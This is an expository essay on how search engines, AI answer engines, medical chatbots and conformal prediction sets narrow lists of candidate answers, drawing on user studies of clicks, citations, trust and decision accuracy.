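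Even in web search, a click is better evidence that a user preferred one result to others than that they judged the page relevant. In the first part of Joachims and colleagues' study, when students skipped one result and clicked on a lower one, judges agreed 81% of the time that the lower one was more relevant, compared with 90% agreement between two judges. But when the researchers reversed the order of the results, students clicked on less relevant ones on average. They often settled for the best of what they saw, much as witnesses do when the culprit is missing from a lineup.

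Systems that learn from clicks can reinforce their own rankings. In Joachims and colleagues' data, the first of two equally relevant results received 20 clicks and the second received four. A system that scored results by counting clicks would rate the first five times as high, making it more likely to stay on top. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doc* (2025) describes a court exhibit showing that Google found this bias in an early measure of clicks and had to correct for it.

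Under the examination model, dividing an item's click rate by the probability that users look at it corrects for differences in attention. In the earlier example, 45% / 0.9 and 15% / 0.3 both give the page's true attractiveness of 50%. But this does not remove the effect of trust. In simulations with both kinds of bias, *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) found that methods that corrected for both attention and trust produced better rankings than those that corrected only for attention.

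Users can also succeed without clicking. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a test of a new ranking in which clicks increased but the estimated number of people who found their answer on the results page fell. A click on a candidate list also may not mean that the user has accepted that candidate. An investigator might open the first candidate's file to rule that person out, and the software would record the same click as it would if the investigator were convinced.

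## How AI answer engines turn search results into one cited answer

A page of search results leaves the choice to the user, even if people strongly favour the first entry. An AI answer engine, such as ChatGPT with web search or Google's AI Overviews, makes much of that choice before the user sees anything. The user then sees "a conclusion, not a list of candidates", according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). To produce it, the engine searches the web, and a language model writes one answer with links to some of the pages found.

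### From a question to a cited answer

The model first decides whether to search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave several models the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that doesn't search answers from what it learned in training, so there is no list of pages to check.

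An AI answer engine turns the user's message into one or more short search queries and receives a ranked set of pages for each. It may read the pages and search again. It then writes an answer and cites some of the pages with links.

Amani and colleagues also studied conversations that 613 users of four chat services had donated. Their results show how much the services differ.

| Service | Queries per prompt | Pages returned per prompt | Share of returned pages cited |
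|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 43 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 17 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 4.6 | 41 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 14 | 34.1% |

The share of pages a model cites can vary with the test conditions. When the researchers ran the 1,000 prompts through the companies' programming interfaces instead of the chat services, Grok 4.3 cited 25.5% of the pages it received, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 39.7% and GPT-5.3-chat cited 10.6%. These prompts were opening messages selected from users' conversations, so the mix of questions differed, and the model versions and built-in instructions may have differed too.

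An uncited page may still have shaped the answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and looked for support for each. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims were supported only by pages the model had retrieved but not cited. Readers therefore cannot tell from the links which pages the model used.

AI answer engines also show fewer sources than ordinary search engines. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran about 56,000 queries and found that six AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while Google and Bing listed 10.3 on their first page. Some of the websites the AI engines cited did not appear in the search engines' results at all, and these made up 37% of all the websites in the data. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews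 were missing from Google's first page of results for the same query. A user who compares an overview with the results below it may therefore not be looking at the candidates Google's model used to write it.

### Where the alternatives drop out

Suppose two chemists are called Helen Ward, one in Leeds and one in Toronto, and a user asks an answer engine where Helen Ward studied. If the first results are mostly about the chemist in Leeds, the model may add "Leeds" to its next query, and every page it then receives will be about her. The answer might cite five pages that agree because the query had already limited the search to her.

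Amani and colleagues found that queries become more specific about names, places and dates from one round of searching to the next, and pick up words from earlier results. This usually helps, because vague queries return poor pages. The earlier conversation also supplies many of the words in the first query, so a user who has been discussing Toronto may well get the right Helen Ward. The researchers did not test ambiguous names, and it is unclear how often narrowing queries this way leads a model to settle on the wrong person.

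An alternative can also fall outside the search engine's cut-off, as in any top-k list. DeepSeek's search returned about five pages per query and ChatGPT's about 14.

Even when disagreement between sources remains after these steps, it can be lost when the model writes the answer. Suppose one page says that a town's bridge opened in 1931, when traffic began crossing it, and another says 1934, when the official ceremony was held. The model could give both dates and explain the difference, or it could write "The bridge opened in 1931" and link to the first page. The second answer would give the reader no sign that another page says 1934.

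### Does a higher place win a citation?

A search engine's ranking could determine which source the reader sees if models favour whichever result comes first, as people do in ordinary search. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5.4 answer 129 everyday questions using web searches that each returned five pages. GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1, and 66.0%, 54.0%, 49.8% and 42.8% of those that first appeared at ranks 2 to 5.

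As with raw click counts, the pages listed first may have been better, so a model unaffected by the order could still cite them most often.

To separate the effect of position from that of content, the researchers looked for pairs of pages that came from the same search and supported the same fact. A different model had to find an exact quotation in each page, without knowing the page's rank or whether GPT-5.4 had cited it. This produced 113 usable pairs, and a human reviewer later confirmed that both pages supported the same fact in 103 of them. The researchers then replayed each recorded conversation with the two pages swapped and everything else unchanged, and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again.

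In the main test, moving a page above its rival raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 1.1 to 14.9 points. The result was no longer statistically significant after correction for sixteen secondary tests. In a separate test on 56 held-out pairs, the effect was 0.0 points, with an interval from −5.4 to 5.4.

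The average raw gap over all ten possible pairs of ranks is about 20 points. This is a fairer benchmark for the 7.9-point change than the 42.3-point gap between ranks 1 and 5, because that gap spans four places and most swaps moved a page by fewer. If position alone caused the raw pattern, and the swapped pairs were spread evenly over the ranks, swapping should have changed citation by about 20 points. The change was two-fifths of that in the main test, there was none in the held-out test, and neither confidence interval reaches 20. Most of the raw gap therefore probably comes from what was on the pages and how well they suited the query.

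Position may still have a modest effect. In the main test, the estimate was 9.6 points for the pairs the human reviewer had confirmed, and 30 points for the ten pairs that swapped first and last place. But nine such swaps in the held-out test showed almost no effect, and with so few pairs neither figure is reliable.

The main test also compared two rewritten versions of one page in each pair, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer, while its rival lost almost none. It is uncertain whether structure made the model more likely to cite the page at all (4.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4). A page can look like a more important source because of its layout and wording, even with the same facts. The researchers could not isolate the cause, because putting each sentence of the prose on its own line helped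 in one test and seemed to hurt in a repeat.

Chance also has a large effect on which pages are cited. When GPT-5.4 answered again from the same material, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page changed. Anyone who tests an answer engine by asking each question once will mistake some of this variation for a preference.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model and one search provider. The researchers replayed the conversations with Grok 4.3, but fewer than half of its first responses followed the required citation format. They also excluded pairs of pages that contradicted each other, so the experiment shows how a model divides credit among sources that agree, but not which answer it adopts when sources disagree, which matters more for collapse.

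### Two sources and one link

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) reached a very different result about position. They ran 252,000 trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2. In each trial, they gave a model a shopping question and two product reviews constructed to differ in one respect, such as whether they mentioned a price. They measured which review the model cited first.

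When the reviews differed only in position, all six models almost always cited the first-listed one first. The estimated odds were about 1,800 to 1 or higher for each model, but such estimates are unstable when the outcome is nearly always the same. Relevance also had a strong influence. The models nearly always cited a review of the right kind of product ahead of an irrelevant one, although each was listed first in half of the trials.

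The two studies are less contradictory than they look. In about 86% of the constructed trials, the answer contained only one distinct link, so at most one review was cited. In the other study, GPT-5.4's answers typically cited six pages, which could include both members of a pair. The constructed reviews also contained the same facts, so the model had little besides their order to choose by. Position may act mainly as a tie-breaker that matters when there is room for only one source. This is only a plausible explanation, because the studies also used different models, questions and instructions.

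An engine that attaches one link to each answer probably resembles the constructed pairs more closely. Its choice between two equally good pages may then depend on their order, and the reader will see only the page it chose.

### What a correct citation shows

A citation is correct if the linked page supports the sentence that cites it. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims from AI Overviews against the cited pages and found that 11.0% lacked support. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, though support for some of that 7.0% may have been behind paywalls the researchers could not get past. Choosing more reputable websites would not necessarily help, because the quality of the sources had little to do with how well they supported the claims.

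A correct citation doesn't rule out the other candidates. If the model writes "Helen Ward studied at Leeds" and links to a page that supports this, the citation is correct even if the user meant another Helen Ward. The page about the other chemist of that name could have supported a different answer equally well.

A correct citation should raise a reader's confidence less when the model could easily have found support for a wrong answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and that the model can find a supporting page for 95% of right answers. A correct citation then raises the probability to 95% if the model can find a supporting page for only 5% of wrong answers, but to only 61% if it can find one for 60% of them. Questions about shared names and disputed dates are closer to the second case, because somebody has published a page for each candidate.

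To rule out an alternative, the model would have to search for the other Helen Ward, or for pages that give 1934, and tell the reader what it found. Similarly, even if Dillon's warrant application had referred accurately to the sergeant's search result, the judge would not have learned from that who else was on the list.

### Fewer readers open the pages

Readers could recover some of the lost alternatives by opening the cited pages or the ordinary results underneath, but Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* suggests that they seldom do. It analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits, although 88% of summaries cited at least three sources.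 They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

These differences do not prove that the summaries caused the change, because summaries appear more often for some kinds of search than others. In the spring of 2026, Xu and colleagues found them on 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 13.7% of all searches. A short factual question may need no click even on an ordinary results page. Pew's researchers also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, so a few users may have seen something different.

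A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoids this problem. They recruited Americans who used Google on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews for 374 randomly chosen participants and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

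| Searches that triggered an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clicks on outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |

The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no overview, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Hiding an overview at the top of the page raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made no difference. However, Google, not the researchers, decided where each overview went, so the searches with lower overviews may have been of a different kind.

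Both groups reported similar search experiences, including how easily they found information. Agarwal and Sen take this as a sign that overviews divert traffic without making search better for users. But the survey did not test whether people found the right answer or knew other answers existed. Someone who reads a wrong date in an overview and looks no further may still be satisfied.

### Links, false links and marked uncertainty

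If hardly anyone follows the links, they may affect most readers mainly by being there. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested this in the spring of 2024 with 4,927 American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. The text was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied what surrounded it. Participants then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

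People trusted the answers more, and were more willing to share them, when the answers included links. The increase was about the same when the researchers had replaced one of the links with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. This doesn't show that people knowingly trusted false sources, because most of the links were still good and participants who didn't click on the bad one might never have noticed it. But a reader who doesn't check citations is as reassured by a bad one as by a good one.

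Other participants saw the text with highlighting. Orange marked statements for which Google had found conflicting evidence or none, and green marked statements for which it had found similar content. Highlighting lowered trust and willingness to share, and the drop was larger when participants saw only orange than when they saw both colours. Li and Aral conclude that showing the system's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low. The design does not fully support this, because nobody saw green highlighting alone. The orange highlighting may have caused the whole drop, and the green may have partly offset it.

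The experiment also measured trust in each answer as a whole. Lower trust is an improvement only if it applies to the doubtful statements, and the experiment did not test whether highlighting helped people tell these from sound ones. People who saw the highlighting spent less time on the answers and clicked less.

### What people kept from a chatbot's suggestions

When people describe symptoms to a chatbot, it often mentions several possible conditions instead of giving one answer, which makes its reply a candidate list in prose. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows what happened to such lists in a trial led by Oxford researchers.

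The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as one involving gallstones. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name all the conditions they thought relevant. Some talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. The conversations date from August to October 2024, so the models are now old.

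Given the full description directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73%, depending on the model. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in their final answers in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The chatbots also did not help people choose the right level of care.

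Part of the loss occurred because participants gave the models incomplete information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary details. Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's account were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. It also describes a test of ChatGPT Health, a newer product, in which the advice for borderline cases often became less urgent if family or friends had played down the symptoms.

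The rest of the loss came after a relevant condition had already appeared on the screen. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. In round numbers, the models offered 0.75 correct conditions and 1.46 wrong ones, and people ended up with 0.5 correct and 0.8 wrong. They had shortened the list considerably, but had done little better than if they had crossed out conditions at random. (The comparison is approximate, because participants could also name conditions that the model had not mentioned.)

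The instructions asked for all relevant conditions, and the scoring did not penalize wrong ones. A participant who copied down every condition the chatbot suggested would have been counted as correct about twice as often as the participants were. Copying the whole list would be a poor way to choose treatment, but the difference shows how much people lowered their scores by narrowing the list themselves.

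*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of voice assistants for self-diagnosis, points out that people without medical training have little basis for comparing possible diagnoses. They may then rely on cues unrelated to the symptoms. One of the Oxford participants explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Newer models would probably suggest more relevant conditions and ask better questions. Bean and colleagues doubt that this alone will be enough, and their figures partly support them, since about half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition still did not name one.

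## Changing how many candidates are shown, and when none is

People in the Oxford trial did hardly better than chance at shortening a chatbot's list of possible conditions. A designer can have the system shorten the list instead, using four main rules. Of the two described earlier, the top-k rule fixes the number of candidates, while the score threshold lets it vary, even down to zero. The third rule, a prediction set, also lets the number vary, but the designer sets its cut-off using past cases with known answers, so that the list contains the right answer at a chosen rate. The fourth is to give a broader category when the specific answers are too uncertain, for example a plant's genus instead of its species.

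The table applies these rules to three photographs in an invented plant app that covers many species. The threshold is a probability of 50%, the prediction set includes species with at least 15%, and the last rule selects the narrowest group with at least 90%. In the last row, the remaining 67% is spread across many unrelated species, none above 10%.

| Wild carrot, cow parsley, hemlock | Top 3 | Threshold | Prediction set | Broader category |
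|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94%, 5%, 1% | All three | Wild carrot | Wild carrot | Wild carrot |
| 62%, 22%, 9% | All three | Wild carrot | Wild carrot, cow parsley | Carrot family |
| 12%, 11%, 10% | All three | Nothing | Nothing | Flowering plant |

A prediction set of this simple kind also uses a threshold, but to control a different error. A face-search threshold limits only how often a search for someone outside the gallery returns anyone. Designers set the prediction set's threshold using cases where the right answer is among the candidates, and it limits only how often that answer is left out.

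### What an empty list costs

A threshold can hide the right person, as the invented police force from earlier illustrates. In 655 of its 1,000 searches, the first candidate's score was not high. If the force returned an empty list in those cases, it would do so correctly in 495 of the 550 searches where nobody on the list was right, but it would also lose 160 of the 450 lists that contained the right person. An officer who took an empty list to mean that the person is not in the database would be wrong at least 24% of the time (160 out of 655).

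Whether the threshold is worth using depends on what reviewers would have done with the lists. If they would have picked someone from 40% of the 495 lists that did not include the right person, the threshold prevents 198 false identifications and loses at most 160 correct ones. If they would have picked someone from only 10%, it prevents about 50 and may still lose 160. A threshold is therefore most useful where reviewers are bad at rejecting wrong candidates, as the passport officers and lineup witnesses described earlier mostly were. It also loses far fewer correct identifications when the photographs are good, as NIST's miss rates showed.

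### Building a prediction set

The usual way to make a prediction set is split conformal prediction. "Split" refers to keeping some cases with known answers apart from those that trained the model. With 99 such cases and an error allowance of 10%, the steps for the plant app are:

1. Take 99 photographs that the app has not learned from and whose species an expert has confirmed.
2. For each, subtract the probability that the app gives the right species from 1. This error score is near 0 if the app strongly favours the right species and near 1 if it hardly considers it.
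3. Sort the 99 error scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, list every species whose error score would be 0.85 or lower.

In the second row of the table, the probabilities of 0.62, 0.22 and 0.09 give error scores of 0.38, 0.78 and 0.91. The first two scores are below the cut-off, so the set contains wild carrot and cow parsley.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the error score of its right species is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is among the 90 smallest, which puts the right species on the list. In general, with *n* cases and an error allowance of α, the cut-off is the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.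 The app's probabilities do not have to be calibrated. If they are badly overconfident, the right species will often have high error scores, which will raise the cut-off.

The 90% is an average over many possible sets of 99 photographs, and a developer has only one set. If the photographs are independent, about 6% of sets would give a cut-off that includes the right species less than 85% of the time. With 999 photographs, about 95% of sets would keep the rate between 88% and 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee, which formally holds for any number of cases, may encourage doctors to rely on far too few cases.

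### Prediction sets against fixed lists

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether a list of varying length helps people more than a fixed one. They assigned each of 450 people to name objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or the types of thing that names in sentences referred to. Participants received no help, the model's top three answers, or a prediction set, whose length varied. The researchers chose the error allowance for the prediction sets so that both kinds of list would contain the right answer about equally often. They told participants this rate but hid the model's scores and ranking.

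The last column of the table gives the gain in accuracy from showing prediction sets instead of the top three, divided by the typical spread between participants.

| Task | Right answer in top 3 | Right answer in set | Average set size | Gain over top 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

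All three gains were statistically significant and of medium size. On the emotions, for example, participants were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with the top three. Sets did not consistently make people faster. On the emotions and the names, the model's first answer was still right more often than the people who had the model's help.

The advantage was greatest when the set contained a single answer. When the researchers made the emotion sets slightly longer, averaging 2.77 answers, accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets contained only one. Much of the benefit seems to come from participants accepting the answer when the model had narrowed the list to one. This helps accuracy, but it is not evidence that prediction sets keep people aware of other possibilities.

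Sets can also become very long. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label images, choosing from 1,000 labels. Participants saw either no suggestions, the model's first suggestion, its top ten, or a prediction set designed to contain the right label 95% of the time. On easy images, the sets were no better than the fixed lists and sometimes worse. On hard but undamaged images, where the sets averaged 8 labels, participants were right 74% of the time with sets, 65% with the top ten and 56% with the first suggestion. Where the sets averaged about 52 labels, participants using them were right only 53% of the time.

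The researchers also damaged some images with blur, snow or frost, unlike anything in the cases behind the cut-off. For the hard ones, the results were:

| Average set size | No suggestions | First suggestion | Top 10 | Prediction set |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| 91 | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

In the second row, people did as well without help as with a set of 91 labels, but much worse with a list of ten. That list contained the right label for only two of the ten images in the group, while the sets contained it for nine. With so few images, the exact figures could easily differ in another experiment. The fixed lists also came with scores and the sets did not, so length was not the only difference between them.

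Still, the two trials are fairly consistent. A set of two or three answers helps when the model is good, while a set of fifty is more like a search task. The number of labels in a set also indicates how hard the case is, but a system could convey that without requiring users to read 91 labels.

### Making people choose from the set

Some researchers go further and forbid answers outside the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected about 194,000 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy images into 16 categories. Alone, people were right 76% of the time and the model 84.8%. Some participants had to choose from the prediction set, while others could also select "Other" and pick any remaining category. The restricted group did better at every competitive error allowance (the rate at which the set may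 omit the correct category).

The researchers' explanation is that people with the "Other" option gave more wrong answers to sets that contained the right answer than they made corrections to sets that left it out. This is only a partial explanation, because some of those wrong answers may have been other candidates in the set, which people without the option could also choose.

Forced choice causes an error when someone would have been right alone but the right answer is not on the list. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, propose limiting how often this happens, and find that a stricter limit can lower overall accuracy. If sets left out the right answer for 10% of images, and people working alone were right about 76% of those images too, forced choice would make 7.6% of all answers wrong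 that would have been right. The real figure is probably lower, because images that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people.

A later trial applied the same idea to a game. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people fight a simulated wildfire, with an AI system limiting which burning squares they could treat at each step. Players with this help scored about 30% higher than players without it, and over 2% higher than the AI system playing alone. The system offered every move that scored close enough to the best one, which is a sensible way to show near-ties. But such a list is never empty, and in this game several moves could be good.

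These experiments do not support forced choice in a face search, because every image in them belonged to one of the available categories. The right person was missing from 550 of the police force's 1,000 lists, so even a perfect reviewer who had to choose someone would make a false identification on each of those.

### What people do with a set

With a calibrated probability for each answer, a reader can work out which action is best on average. A prediction set does not show which of its answers are more likely, so there is no single best way to use one, as Hullman and colleagues point out. They describe several ways people might use one.

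A walker who already thinks the plant is wild carrot may look for it in the set and feel confirmed on finding it, even though cow parsley is there too. Another may use the set to limit what needs checking, and look only for differences between the two plants. A third may treat both as equally likely and pick one, which turns the list into an identification without new evidence and ignores the difference between 62% and 22%.

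A cautious reader may prepare for whichever member of the set would be worst. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this strategy gives someone who has only the set the best result that can be guaranteed in all but the allowed share of cases. But that share can include the cases that matter most. Suppose the list shows wild carrot and cow parsley but omits hemlock, at 9%. Neither listed plant is deadly, so a cautious forager might eat the root. The method counts omitting hemlock as one error, the same as omitting a daisy. A reader who also considers similar plants might think of hemlock, but only by knowing more than the list shows.

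Zhang and colleagues asked participants how they had used the suggestions. Of those shown prediction sets, about 39% said they looked at the set first and then judged its members, and about 23% said they formed their own idea first and then checked it. Only 26 said they trusted the suggestions, and half of those concentrated on the top ones. The researchers had sorted each set by the model's confidence, so users can favour the top candidates as they can in any ranked list.

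### Where the guarantee stops

The promised rate is an average across photographs, so the chance that a particular list contains the right species may be higher or lower. Suppose 800 of 1,000 photographs are easy and their lists contain the right species 99% of the time, while the lists for the other 200 contain it 54% of the time. The overall rate is 90%, but a user with a difficult plant has only slightly more than an even chance that the right species is listed.

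Rare species are especially likely to be left off the list. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, tested several methods on photographs of 1,081 species from the plant app Pl@ntNet, all with a 90% target for including the correct species. The table shows how many species were listed for fewer than half of their own photographs.

| Method | Average set size | Species listed less than half the time |
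|---|---:|---:|
| One cut-off for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| One cut-off, adjusted for rarity | 2.57 | 180 |
| A separate cut-off for each species | 780 | 0 |

If each species has its own cut-off, a species with very few test photographs has to go on almost every list, because there is too little evidence to leave it off. An expert who could recognize the plant among 780 names would benefit, but someone who picked one at random would almost always be wrong. The adjustment for rarity is a better compromise. It divides the app's probability for each species by how common that species is in the training photographs. Ding and colleagues also gave extra weight to endangered species, so the sets included them more often and were only slightly larger on average. A designer could give hemlock extra weight in the same way.

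In randomised trials, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that prediction sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Making the sets contain the right answer equally often for every group widened this gap. Groups that were harder for the model to classify needed longer sets to reach the same rate, and people used longer sets less effectively. The researchers recommend equalising the length of the sets instead.

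The guarantee also assumes that the right answer is among those the system can give. The three-species app described earlier did not cover giant hogweed and gave it a 94% probability of being wild carrot. With a cut-off of 15%, its prediction set would contain only wild carrot. The user would see one name, perhaps with a stated reliability of 90%, which would not apply to species the app does not cover.

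A set with only one label looks just like an identification, even when that label is right. When Zhang and colleagues tested their method on images, 13,967 of the 25,000 sets contained at most one label. The right label was in 96.1% of these, but in the other cases, about 545, the user would have seen a single wrong label or none at all.

### Empty sets and "none of these"

An empty prediction set is a poor signal that the right answer is missing. In the third row of the first table, the set was empty because the app had spread its probability over many species, all of which it knew. A very accurate model can also produce empty sets if the designer allows more errors than its first answers make. If the first answer is right 95% of the time and the designer allows 10% errors, the method has to leave out a correct first answer in at least 5% of all cases to reach 10%, and those lists will be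 empty.

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes smaller sets as better, with the empty set as a special case. If the right answer must be among the known ones, an empty set is wrong, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let participants choose from all 16 categories when the set was empty. Their later work on harm always keeps the first answer on the list. This is reasonable for sorting images into known categories, but it would prevent a face search from returning no candidates.

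Making "none of these" a possible answer with its own score would be clearer. The developer would then include people from outside the gallery in the cases used to set the cut-off. A result could show one man's picture beside the main alternative, "nobody in the gallery". The promised rate would hold only if later searches included the same proportion of outsiders as those cases, and if they were equally hard to recognize as outsiders. No trial has tested how police reviewers would read such a result.

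Relying on readers to choose "none of these" is less dependable. In the robbery experiment by Stewart and Kukucka, most participants chose someone from each list, although "none of them" was the right answer to both. The "Other" option in the image experiment lowered accuracy, although there it meant a different category, not that there was no answer. When the right answer is on the list, such an option leads some readers to miss it. The option is still necessary when the person sought may not be on the list, because without it even a reader who recognizes nobody must choose someone.

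### Genus instead of species

A prediction set can sometimes be useful without a choice between its members, if they have enough in common. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) tested prediction sets on cancer data. When the model's first answer was wrong, the set still contained the right one in 79.7% of cases, though this figure depends on set size, since a set of every possible answer would score 100%. In one breast cancer case, the set contained two named subtypes and "indeterminate". Both subtypes respond to hormones but differ in their level of HER2, a protein that affects treatment, so the set indicated which laboratory test was needed. The study did not test whether doctors would use the set that way.

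A system can do this openly by adding up probabilities. If an app gives 48% to one species of oak and 45% to another, it can answer "oak" with 93% probability. The user gets a single answer that the evidence supports. Wild carrot, cow parsley and hemlock belong to three different genera, so the app has to answer "carrot family" to reach 93%. That answer would also be right for giant hogweed, even if the app's training data included no examples of it. It would be wrong for yarrow, which has similar flat clusters of white flowers but belongs to the daisy family.

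The broader answer has to be narrow enough for the user's purpose. "Oak" may be enough for a walker, but not for a botanist mapping the two species. The carrot family includes both vegetables and deadly poisonous plants, so "carrot family" could be correct and still mislead a forager into thinking a plant is safe. A face search usually has no broader category worth reporting, because an investigator needs one person.

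There is little evidence on how people respond to such answers. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose participants could browse the labels in a tree, where types of car were listed under "automobile", for example. On the hardest damaged images, answers from people with large prediction sets averaged 3.4 steps from the right label in this tree, compared with 4.2 steps for those with smaller sets. But participants had to give a specific label and could not answer with a broader category such as "automobile".

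## Changing the words, numbers and warnings around candidates

After choosing how many candidates to show, a designer has to choose the words and numbers to put beside them. These can affect whether users read the same three names as an identification or as possibilities.

### One list in five forms

Suppose the invented police force described earlier searches for a man filmed stealing a bicycle, and the software returns Reed, Shaw and Moss, in that order. Across all the force's searches, the first candidate is the right person 40% of the time, a lower-ranked candidate is the right person 5% of the time, and the right person is not on the list 55% of the time. For this example, the 5% splits into 4% for second place and 1% for third.

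| Form | What the investigator sees |
|---|---|
| Names in order | 1. Reed, 2. Shaw, 3. Moss |
| Similarity percentages | Reed 93%, Shaw 91%, Moss 88% |
| Calibrated probabilities | None of these 55%, Reed 40%, Shaw 4%, Moss 1% |
| Frequencies | In 100 searches like this, the first candidate was right in 40, another candidate in 5, and nobody on the list in 55 |
| Evidence for each candidate | Reed. Fits: jaw and hairline. Does not fit: no known link to the town. Would settle it: his shift records, fingerprints on the bicycle lock. (Shaw and Moss have similar entries.) |

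The investigator can learn from the bare names only that Reed's picture resembles the probe most, but they make it easy to assume that Reed is probably the thief, or at least that one of the three is.

The similarity percentages usefully show that Shaw came close behind Reed, but they may also lead the investigator to read 93% as a probability. The percentages can't be probabilities, because they total 272%. At most one of the three men is the thief, so their probabilities could not total more than 100%. An investigator who receives only Reed's name and score can't make this check.

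With calibrated probabilities, the investigator can see that the thief is probably not on the list. "None of these" comes first here because it is the most likely outcome, and putting it at the top might help because people strongly favour first items. But a reader who compares only the names will see that Reed is ten times as likely as Shaw and may still treat him as the thief. The 40% also looks specific to Reed, although it is how often first candidates in general are correct.

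The frequencies make that origin clear, but "searches like this" is vague. The first candidate is right in 40 of every 100 searches overall, 81 of every 100 with a high first score, and 18 of every 100 without one, so an honest label has to specify which searches it covers. Even then, the reader may assume that a picture is typical of that group when it is much darker than most.

The investigator can learn what to do next only from the statement of evidence. But it gives no probability, and it encourages readers to count the points for and against. Reed's jaw and hairline are part of the resemblance that put him on the list, so they add little new evidence, and one good alibi would outweigh both. An investigator who already suspects Reed may also write down only the evidence against him.

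Dillon's investigator could have filled in an entry like this. According to the ACLU, Dillon told the investigator by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose, but the investigator neither checked it against the footage nor recorded the call. Footage of the suspect's earlier visits to the restaurant might also have shown the suspect's face more clearly. A form with a blank line for "would settle it" would have made the investigator think about such checks, although he could have left the line empty.

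A designer can combine these forms. For a police search, it seems best to show the frequencies first and then the evidence for each candidate, so that users learn that every candidate may be wrong and then see how to check.

### What experiments show about words and numbers

The newest research is about how AI answers word their doubt. The hedging covered by the 2026 review *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* did not make people more accurate, but two earlier experiments suggest when hedging can improve accuracy.

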